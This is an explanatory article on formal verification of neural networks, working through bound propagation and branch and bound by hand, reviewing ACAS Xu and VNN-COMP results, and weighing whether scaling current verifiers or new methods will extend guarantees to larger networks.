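# Guarantees for neural networks: why verification may need new methods and not only more compute

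## What a guarantee about a neural network is and how verifiers produce one

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove, by computation, that a trained neural network obeys a stated rule on every input in a stated set. Their work extends formal methods, the older discipline of proving properties of software and circuits, to programs that nobody wrote by hand. A neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose constants, called parameters, are set by training on data. An engineer can inspect every parameter and still be unable to tell how the network will treat an input that no one has tried. This matters in practice because changes to a picture that are too slight for a person to notice can switch the decision of an accurate image classifier, a problem that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes as unresolved.

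Programs that attempt such proofs are called verifiers, and the leading ones share one method. They compute bounds on what the network can output, and where those bounds are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into cases and compute again. This method has produced proofs about small networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which covers the field's annual competition, lists benchmark networks ranging from a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. Large language models have billions of parameters, and researchers disagree on whether guarantees can reach large networks by running today's verifiers on more hardware or whether the method itself must change.

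New verification methods could depart from the standard procedure in three ways. A proof could be about a single answer from the network, or about the system around it, instead of the network itself. Developers could train networks from the start so that proofs about them take little computation. Or a verifier could show that a claim holds with some probability rather than with certainty. The standard procedure is simple enough to carry out by hand on a small example.

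### The network, the rule and the verdict

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list v from the layer before and computes

ReLU(Wv + b),

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x), which acts on each number separately. Each number in a layer belongs to one neuron. When the weighted sum that reaches a ReLU neuron is positive, the neuron is on and passes the sum along unchanged; otherwise it is off and passes along zero. Networks also use other activation functions, several of which verifiers can handle, but the ReLU is the standard case and it has a convenient feature. Once one fixes which neurons are on and which are off, the whole network becomes a linear function of its input, and linear functions are easy to reason about. The difficulty of verification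 comes from the bend in each ReLU at zero.

The field's oldest benchmark is a set of neural networks for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft variant of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X family. Its horizontal logic issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers first computed this logic as a table of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that even after thinning, the table held 600 million numbers and took up over 2GB. That was too large for certified avionics, for which they estimated that a size under 120MB would be suitable. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

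*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early prototype of this system as its test case. The prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds), 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, and this version of the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

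A rule for such a network has a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues write the verification problem as the question whether

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

where f is the network. A precise statement of this kind, which fixes the allowed outputs for the inputs in question, is a specification. One of the ten that Katz and colleagues checked deals with an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its P confines the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and the bearing to within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, requires the intruder to fly in almost exactly the opposite direction, and sets minimum speeds of 980 and 960 feet per second for the two aircraft. Its Q requires that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. Rules of this sort apply across a whole region of flight conditions, and they come from what the aircraft is for, without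 reference to any item of training data.

They are also easy to get slightly wrong. Another of the ten required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The Reluplex verifier found inputs that broke this rule in 35 of the 36 networks to which it applied. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they can keep recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, which meant that the fault was in the specification.

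For image recognition, engineers can seldom write a rule about the content at all. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives the example of handwritten digits, where a formal definition of what separates a 2 from a 7 in all common handwriting styles is so hard to produce that people leave the task to a trained network in the first place. The usual substitute is local robustness: choose one input and require the network's decision to stay the same for everything near it. In the definition that Katz and colleagues use, a network is δ-locally robust at an input x if

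for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so every pixel in a picture may change at once, each by at most δ. A proof of local robustness covers infinitely many inputs, but they are all variations on one picture, and the verifier has to produce a new proof for the next picture. The definition requires the label to stay the same across these variations, but the label may be wrong.

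No amount of testing can establish either sort of rule. Each test checks one input, and a continuous range always contains more inputs between the ones tested. An earlier certification procedure for the collision-avoidance logic used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient to prove that the networks contain no faulty behaviour. Verification covers every input in the set by reasoning about the set as a whole. Testing can still disprove a rule, since one bad input is enough, and some verifiers begin with it. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first tries a fixed number of simulated inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them breaks the rule.

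A verifier that finishes returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the property) or the answer "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers are typically still sound, but they leave some problems unsolved (König, 2025, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*). Accordingly, VNN-COMP 2025 awarded 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. One entrant that year, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling carefully spaced inputs and reports that the property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes that verdict as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox is therefore a tester in the sense used above, no matter how many samples it draws.

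Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated rounding error every few thousand steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this raises confidence without guaranteeing soundness.

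### A proof worked through by hand

Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons, and the output

z = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x).

The rule to prove is that z never exceeds 0.6. With only one input, the graph is easy to draw. It shows that z is 0 until x reaches −0.5, rises to 0.5 at x = 0 and stays there, so the rule holds with a margin of 0.1. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to use bounds to prove a rule like this.

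**Intervals.** Bound propagation means computing, layer by layer, limits between which each neuron's value must lie. The simplest version tracks only a lowest and a highest value. The sum x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the first neuron outputs something between 0 and 1.5. The second neuron receives x itself, between −1 and 1, and outputs something between 0 and 1. The output z can be no larger than the highest first value minus the lowest second value:

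z ≤ 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

This bound is valid, but it is far above 0.6, so it does not prove the guarantee. The first neuron outputs 1.5 only at x = 1, and the second outputs 0 only when x is zero or negative, so no input produces both values. The interval calculation ignores the fact that both neurons receive the same x.

**The triangle.** To keep that fact, a verifier needs constraints in which x still appears, and it wants them to be linear. This calls for a relaxation, i.e. the replacement of the network's exact behaviour by a simpler set that contains it. Suppose that a ReLU neuron receives a value c that lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Ehlers encloses its output d with three inequalities:

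d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

On a graph these cut out a triangle. The two lower edges are the two straight pieces of the ReLU itself, and the upper edge is the line that joins its endpoints. For the first neuron of the example, c is x + 0.5, l is −0.5 and u is 1.5, so the upper edge becomes

1.5 × (x + 0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75(x + 1).

The second neuron enters z with a minus sign, so here the lower edges matter: its output is at least 0 and at least x. Together,

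z ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − max(0, x).

The right-hand side rises with x when x is negative and equals 0.75 − 0.25x when x is positive, so it peaks at 0.75 when x = 0. This bound is half the previous one but still above 0.6, so the verifier cannot prove the property. It cannot report a violation either, because the true output at x = 0 is 0.5. The value 0.75 comes from a point inside the triangle that the real network never reaches.

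Ehlers finds such peaks with linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. Running it again and again on a big network takes a long time, and the fastest current verifiers use a cheaper variant with only one lower line per neuron. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) sets out the usual form: keep the upper edge of the triangle, and bound the output from below by αc, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. In the example this gives

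z ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − αx = 0.75 + (0.75 − α)x,

and over the range from −1 to 1 the largest value of that expression is 0.75 + |0.75 − α|. Setting α to 0 yields 1.5, no better than intervals. Setting it to 1 yields 1. At α = 0.75 the term in x vanishes and the bound is 0.75, exactly what the full triangle gave. Every value of α produces a valid bound, so the verifier can tune α by the same gradient methods that train networks, and can break off the tuning at any moment without endangering soundness. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes bounds of this family as the basis of state-of-the-art verification and, once tuned, as competitive with those from linear programming.

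*BaB-prob* (2025) describes how a verifier works backwards through a network with many layers. The verifier starts from the output and substitutes the lines for each layer in turn until only the network's input is left. This gives two linear functions of the input, and the true output always lies between them. On a box-shaped input set, a linear function takes its largest value at a corner, so the verifier can compute the final number without further search.

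No choice of α can bring the bound in the example below 0.75, because the triangle allows that value. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases, one with the second neuron on and one with it off.

If x is at least 0, the second neuron is on and outputs x. The first neuron now receives at least 0.5, so it must be on too, and outputs x + 0.5. Neither has a bend left in this range, and

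z = (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5.

The split helps here only because x stays in the formula as a symbol. With plain intervals, the result would still be 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

If x is at most 0, the second neuron is off and outputs 0. The first neuron's input is between −0.5 and 0.5, so it may be on or off, but it outputs at most 0.5. Therefore z ≤ 0.5.

In both cases z stays below 0.6, and together they cover every x from −1 to 1, so this proves the rule. This procedure, called branch and bound, splits a problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. It also makes a verifier complete. A relaxation alone may never give an answer other than "unknown", but a case in which every neuron is fixed as on or off contains no relaxation, so linear programming either proves the rule for that case or finds a real input that breaks it. If the rule had been z ≤ 0.4, the first case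 would have produced such an input immediately, because z is 0.5 for every positive x in the range.

### How the cases multiply

Both neurons in the example can be on or off within the input range, which makes them unstable. A neuron is stable when its bounds lie on one side of zero. It is then already linear and needs neither relaxation nor splitting. Two unstable neurons allow four on-off patterns, and each further one doubles the number, so k unstable neurons can require up to 2ᵏ cases. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues report that general-purpose solvers, which work through the patterns, do encounter this exponential growth in practice. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large class of problems for which no one knows an algorithm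 that is always fast.

The example needed only two cases out of four. One pattern is impossible, because the first neuron is off only when x is below −0.5 and the second is on only when x is above 0. When x is at least 0, the first neuron is always on, so it needed no split of its own. When x is at most 0, the first neuron remained unstable, but the bound was already good enough without splitting it.

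Real verifiers save most of their work in the same ways. In Ehlers' search, a solver fixes neurons one at a time and checks the linear constraints after each choice. If the choices so far contradict the constraints, the search discards every pattern that includes them. Such contradictions often involve only a few neurons, which makes the saving large. Ruling out one on-off pattern for ten neurons out of k removes 2ᵏ⁻¹⁰ cases in one step. Reluplex benefited most from the way a split tightens the bounds on other neurons. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the tighter bounds had often fixed all the rest.

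One ACAS Xu rule requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, or some 37,000 splits per network. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47. A full search tree of that depth would have more than 100 trillion leaves, so pruning had removed nearly all of them. Even so, the proofs averaged more than two and a half hours each, a long time for a network of 300 neurons.

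Proof time also depends heavily on the size of the input set. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five points in one of the networks. At one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for δ = 0.025, 1,331 seconds for δ = 0.05, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1. A tenfold increase in δ made the proof take some 2,400 times as long. As in the small example, a wider range of inputs pushes more neurons' bounds across zero, which leaves more to split, and stretches the triangles, which loosens each bound. Reluplex delivered no answer at all for one of the ten rules, that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. This rule ranged over every angle and almost every distance and speed.

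Since so much depends on pruning, much current research aims to tighten bounds and choose better splits. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which verifiers limit by tightening all bounds again after each split. Verifiers can also split the input range instead of the neurons. That works well with five inputs but badly with thousands of pixels, where halving the range of one pixel changes very little. PyRAT, a French verifier, therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reuses the linear bounds that a verifier has already computed as extra constraints, to remove parts of a case before splitting it further. The developers of the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, told the 2025 competition that this technique could more than halve both problem size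 and running time on one family of control problems.

### From Reluplex to graphics processors

Before 2017, according to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as a single hidden layer with 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex extended the simplex method, the classical linear programming algorithm. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, fixes these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after five fixes have failed to resolve it. A few months later Ehlers published Planet, which combined the triangle relaxation with a solver for logical formulas. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) then described Reluplex and Planet as two versions of branch and bound, which separates the quality of the bounds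 from the choice of splits. Linear programming remained the slow part. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many cases at once, but it could not take full account of a split. Assuming that a neuron deep inside the network is on restricts the inputs to an irregular region, and the propagated bounds missed much of that restriction. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, fixed this by adding an adjustable parameter β for each split neuron, which carries the restriction into the bound. They reported speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with linear programming. Their algorithm became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition VNN-COMP in 2021 and again in 2025. In 2025, four of the seven ranked tools ran on machines with GPUs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International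 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that the competition aims to compare verifiers objectively by scalability and speed.

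## The case for scaling the verifiers we have

With k unstable neurons, a verifier has to check 2ᵏ cases at worst. Developers who keep improving branch and bound are betting that the problems engineers pose are much easier than that. α,β-CROWN's developers, in an account that Ladner and colleagues reprint, call its combination of GPU bound propagation and branch and bound "a powerful and scalable neural network verifier". On this view, faster hardware and steady improvements to the bounds and the splits will let verifiers handle larger networks without a change of method.

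### A precedent in logic

SAT solving is a precedent for this view. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Like verification, it is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, on formulas with far more variables than an exhaustive search could handle. Much of this success comes from conflict-driven clause learning. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies a few guesses that caused it and adds a rule against combining them, much as Ehlers' search discards on-off patterns.

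Neural network verifiers also use this idea. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, combines clause learning with bounds on the network. α,β-CROWN derives additional linear constraints, known as cutting planes, from its own search.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP built from 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. He encoded each formula as a ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose inputs represent the variables. Half of the network computes the formula, and the other half checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and two other tools solved all 100. NNV and its successor n2v found a satisfying assignment for each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the others unsatisfiable. These formulas are small, and a dedicated SAT solver would solve them almost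 instantly. The benchmark therefore shows that good verifiers can handle a worst-case construction of modest size, but it provides little evidence about larger ones.

### Nine years on the same aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu networks provide better evidence of progress, because the problems have stayed the same since 2017. VNN-COMP uses the original ten rules, checking four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Reluplex needed hours for some of these proofs. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newcomer called Vibecheck each solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT completed each of the first 45 proofs on the published list in under three seconds, excluding startup time.

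Part of this gain comes from the speed of GPUs. Reluplex made about four splits a second on the rule that took it 110 hours. The ACAS Xu figures in *Clip-and-Verify* imply that α,β-CROWN handles about 25,000 cases a second. A Reluplex split is not quite the same unit as an α,β-CROWN case, but the gap in speed is far too large for that to matter.

Hardware alone would not have been enough. If each further level of splitting doubles the number of cases, using a thousand GPUs instead of one allows only about ten more levels. The argument for scaling therefore depends on the bounds continuing to improve, so that the search can stop earlier.

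### What the competitions show

VNN-COMP tests tools on a wider range of problems and on fairly modest equipment. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The time limits of all the instances in a benchmark can add up to at most six hours. Each team picks one of three types of rented Amazon machine that cost the same, one with many processor cores and two with a GPU. The larger GPU has 24 GB of memory. On each benchmark the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 18 instances counts as much as one with 1,000.

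The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks. The regular track consisted of the 16 that at least half of the participants had voted for, and the other nine formed an extended track. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox followed. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances and NeuralSAT solved 2,437. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the best tools seemed to be converging on "GPU-enabled linear bound propagation methods using a branch-and-bound framework".

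The results from Lisbon in July 2026 fit that description as well. Ten of the thirteen ranked tools ran on GPU machines, including PyRAT, which had run on a machine without a GPU the year before. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108, followed by PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. NeuralSAT would have placed higher if the organisers had not counted 86 of its answers on one benchmark as wrong. α,β-CROWN also received credit for all 245 instances of the extended track.

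The rise from 2,575 to 3,164 does not measure a year's progress, because the regular track gained eight benchmarks in between. Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks designed for year-to-year comparison among their ideas for future competitions. The 94% also depends partly on safeNLP, a benchmark about classifying sentences with networks of some 4,000 parameters. It supplies almost a third of the instances, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of them. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%.

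Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, failed to solve, 190 come from five benchmarks that test whether an image classifier keeps its label when every pixel may change slightly. Seventy-seven involve vision transformers, 40 involve networks for the CIFAR-100 image collection, and 22 come from a set that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University chose, partly for its difficulty, from networks trained with the aim of making proofs easier. α,β-CROWN solved almost every instance involving aircraft advisories, database indexes and controllers.

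Kaulen also entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, computes tuned bounds once and stops if they are too loose, without ever splitting the problem. SuperSimple proved 544 properties in the regular track, and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and attempted fewer benchmarks, but the results suggest that most of the proofs in the competition require more than one round of good bounds.

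### Why the number of parameters misleads

Both sides of the dispute often cite the size of the largest verified network, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The table lists six benchmarks from the 2026 regular track in order of size.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label when between one and all of the input values change | 18 of 18 |
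| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Output stays above or below a given number | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label when every pixel changes slightly | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about advisories | 186 of 186 |
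| LSNC-ReLU drone controller | 275 | 6 | The drone returns to a stable state | 80 of 80 |

VGG16 is roughly 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 instance and failed on more than a third of the vision transformer instances. Much of this difference comes from the specifications. Some VGG16 instances allow only a single pixel to change, so in the first layer only the neurons whose window covers that pixel can change value. The change spreads in later layers, but it starts out so small that few neurons come near the bend in their ReLU. The verifier can then treat most of the 138 million parameters as part of a linear function. Other instances let all 150,528 input values change, and their difficulty depends on how far each value may move.

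The vision transformers are tiny by practical standards, with two or three layers, and they classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, had to make them shallow and narrow and replace one of the usual components with a simpler one before verification was feasible. The obstacle is attention, a mechanism in which the network multiplies quantities that each depend on the input. Unlike a ReLU, a product of two varying quantities does not become linear after a split, so splitting tightens the bound without ever making it exact.

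The proposers also removed every image that simple bounds could already handle, so 123 out of 200 is a result on hard cases. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Ladner and colleagues do not comment on this result, but it deserves some suspicion because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. A false proof would probably go unnoticed here, because the proposers had filtered out images with known counterexamples.

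Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true properties of the drone controller at the bottom of the table, a network with 275 parameters. These properties cover whole regions of the drone's possible motions, whereas those of the image classifiers cover only small changes to one image.

Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes networks harder to verify without changing their outputs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen take a network and a property from an earlier competition and rewrite the network so that stable neurons become unstable. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, while NNV solved 57. If difficulty depends on unstable neurons and the width of the input set, supporters of scaling can reasonably say that size alone is no barrier. But then they can't cite VGG16 as proof that verification has reached networks with 138 million parameters in general.

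### One recent advance taken apart

The pruning method in *Clip-and-Verify* is a good example of the improvements this view relies on. It addresses an inefficiency in the standard search. Each split makes tighter limits possible for the hidden neurons, but recomputing them all can take ten seconds per case for a network with about 6,200 hidden neurons. Existing programs therefore keep the limits from the start of the search, which fit less well as the cases shrink.

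Clipping shrinks the case the verifier has to check. Even when a linear bound on the output is too loose to prove the rule for a whole case, it often proves the rule for part of the case, and the verifier can remove that part.

The small network from the previous section, z = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, shows the effect. The rule was z ≤ 0.6, and the best single bound was 0.75, which led to a split. Two of the looser bounds are more useful here. Setting α to 0 and to 1 gives

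z ≤ 0.75(x + 1) and z ≤ 0.75 − 0.25x.

The first is at most 0.6 wherever x ≤ −0.2, and the second wherever x ≥ 0.6, so the rule can only fail between −0.2 and 0.6. On that interval x + 0.5 is positive, so the first neuron is on and outputs exactly x + 0.5. The second neuron outputs at least x, so z ≤ (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5, which completes the proof without any split.

With many inputs, what is left after a cut is a box with a slanted side. The cheaper version of the method, relaxed clipping, replaces this shape by the smallest box that contains it and updates all hidden limits for the smaller box. In the example with 6,200 neurons this takes 0.3 seconds instead of ten. Complete clipping keeps the slanted side. For each neuron it selects, it looks for the lowest value of a linear function a·x + c over the part of the box where g·x + h ≤ 0. This is a linear program with as many unknowns as the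 network has inputs, but its answer equals the maximum over a single number β ≥ 0 of

(a + βg)·m − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ| εⱼ + c + βh,

where m is the centre of the box and εⱼ is half its width in direction j. As a function of β this is a concave curve made of straight pieces, and it can only bend where some aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. The verifier sorts those points and reads off the peak. If several constraints apply, it adjusts one β at a time. On a GPU, a round of this took 0.0028 seconds, against 2.47 seconds for a leading commercial solver that the researchers had limited to ten steps.

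The effects on three families of problems were as follows.

| Problems | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million cases, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

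The first row shows a 96% cut in cases but only a 27% cut in time, because each remaining case takes longer to process. In the last row, complete clipping halved the number of cases but made the run 80% slower. The number of properties proved rose by one for ACAS Xu and stayed the same in the other two families, where α,β-CROWN had little or nothing left to gain.

*Clip-and-Verify* also reports larger gains on harder problems, including controllers for a simulated drone. Here the verifier must show that a quantity resembling energy keeps falling over a large region of positions and speeds, so that the drone always settles. α,β-CROWN could not finish the standard version of this task within the three-day limit. Relaxed clipping finished it in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22, after more than a billion cases. For a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.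 An engineer would want this kind of guarantee about a controller's overall behaviour, although the network and its environment are both small.

The gains on image classifiers are modest. Combined with cutting planes, clipping raised the number of proofs from 121 to 131 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, out of at most 168 possible, and from 138 to 144 on a similar benchmark with larger images, out of a possible 157. On vision transformers, clipping cut the average time per proof from 22 to 11 seconds and raised the share of properties proved from 59% to 61%.

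### What the view predicts

If the optimists are right, variants of branch and bound on GPUs should keep winning the next few competitions, as they did the last two. Refining these methods should bring results close to the ceiling on image benchmarks whose networks have a few million parameters. Control problems that now take a day should take minutes, as happened with ACAS Xu.

The range of properties should widen as well. In 2026 VNN-COMP introduced a new version of its specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, which can express properties that relate several networks or several runs of one network. All benchmarks in the regular track were already available in the new format, and α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck could handle most or all of the extended benchmarks, which were available only in that format. Ladner and colleagues hope this will lead people to propose harder problems.

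The riskiest prediction concerns transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The NeuralSAT team has begun to work on them with *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper on bounds for large GPT models. A language model with one billion parameters is still more than 10,000 times as large as the vision transformers in the competition, and size is only part of the difficulty. Supporters of scaling should expect that by about 2028 α,β-CROWN or a successor will prove most of the 77 instances it missed in 2026, and that someone will enter a transformer with millions of parameters on which the tools make progress. If the tally on the small transformers stays near 123 while the hardware and the bounds improve, better versions of the present method will have stopped producing gains on the networks where people most want guarantees.

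## The case that more compute will not be enough

Doubts about scaling have support from a US government agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF). With the private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, NSF offered $20 million over two years for research on learning-enabled systems, which are systems, such as aircraft or software services, with at least one component trained on data. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that proving such a component safe for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". The funders expected that researchers would often have to argue for safety from systematically generated data about realistic but pessimistic conditions.

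Grantees of the programme met other AI safety researchers at a University of Pennsylvania workshop in February 2025. The participants included developers of several leading verifiers, namely Huan Zhang of the α,β-CROWN team, ThanhVu Nguyen of NeuralSAT and Taylor Johnson of NNV. In the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), they write that formal verification provides real guarantees but suffers from "serious scalability challenges" and often cannot handle properties that lack a mathematical form. They also write that strong bounds on large language models are difficult to achieve in practice.

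The most specific statement comes from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists verification as research gap 8 and calls for research "to advance scaling, and to pursue novel (beyond scaling) approaches". It says that getting meaningful safety guarantees by scaling existing methods is "not feasible" for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

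These expert judgements prove nothing by themselves. The Academies based their view of the leading verifiers on a 2022 paper and the 2023 competition, and clipping has since produced a few more proofs on both sets of image classifiers they called difficult. Supporters of scaling can also point out that gap 8 includes a need for more scaling too. But the Academies are doubtful because branch and bound needs exponentially more computation as the depth of splitting grows. A cleverer verifier probably could not avoid that growth on every network, for a mathematical reason that can be shown with a network small enough to write on one line.

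### A logic puzzle written as a network

Take three conditions, or clauses, on two variables that are each true or false:

(x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₂).

No assignment satisfies all three. The last clause makes x₂ false, the first then makes x₁ true, and that breaks the second.

Now write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each clause a ReLU neuron that is positive when the clause is broken and zero when it holds:

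ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂).

The middle neuron, for example, outputs 1 when x₁ is true and x₂ is false, the only assignment that makes the second clause false. It outputs 0 for the other three assignments.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and those could spoil the translation. If every clause had three different variables, setting all of them to one half would switch off every clause neuron, whether or not the formula had a solution. So for each variable we add the term

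x − ReLU(2x − 1),

which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses for the same purpose. The term equals x up to one half and 1 − x from there on, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. The whole network is

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) + x₁ − ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + x₂ − ReLU(2x₂ − 1).

The clause neurons and added terms are never negative on the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so F can reach zero only at a corner that satisfies every clause. No corner does in this example. F equals 1 at all four corners and is larger everywhere else on the square. The rule "F is above zero on the whole square" is therefore true, and a verifier that proves it has proved that the formula has no solution. If we drop the third clause, F falls to zero at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, and a verifier that reports this counterexample has found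 a satisfying assignment.

The same recipe turns any formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with one hidden layer of m + 2n neurons, and a computer can write that network down almost instantly. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast solver for every formula. Katz and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that verification is NP-complete. An algorithm that is always fast for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all the others. That would mean P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

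### How far the hardness theorems reach

Supporters of scaling reply that a theorem about the worst network of a given size does not show how long the proof for a particular aircraft controller will take, because training sets a network's weights to fit data, not to encode a logic puzzle. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that developers can also bias training towards networks in which most neurons are stable. Supporters also note that SAT solvers work well in practice on a problem with the same worst-case complexity.

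This is the best argument the scaling view has, and no known theorem refutes it. Several results do close off weaker versions of it.

Even an approximate answer may be hard to guarantee. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest change to an input that alters a network's decision, measured by adding up the changes to all coordinates. They proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can estimate this number to within a factor of 0.99 ln n on every network, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, the factor is about nine. The theorem does not rule out a fast method that is usually accurate. Most benchmarks also use a different measure of distance, the largest change to any one pixel.

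A network with few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu, can still be hard to verify if it has more than one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, having few inputs does make verification manageable. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, finds the exact highest output of networks with three inputs and 32 hidden neurons by checking at most 8,436 candidate points, although 32 neurons have about 4.3 billion on-off patterns. For networks with more layers, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a whole truth assignment in a single input number, whose base-4 digits are 1 for each true variable and 3 for each false one. Deciding whether any number of this form brings the output of a narrow network to zero is NP-complete.

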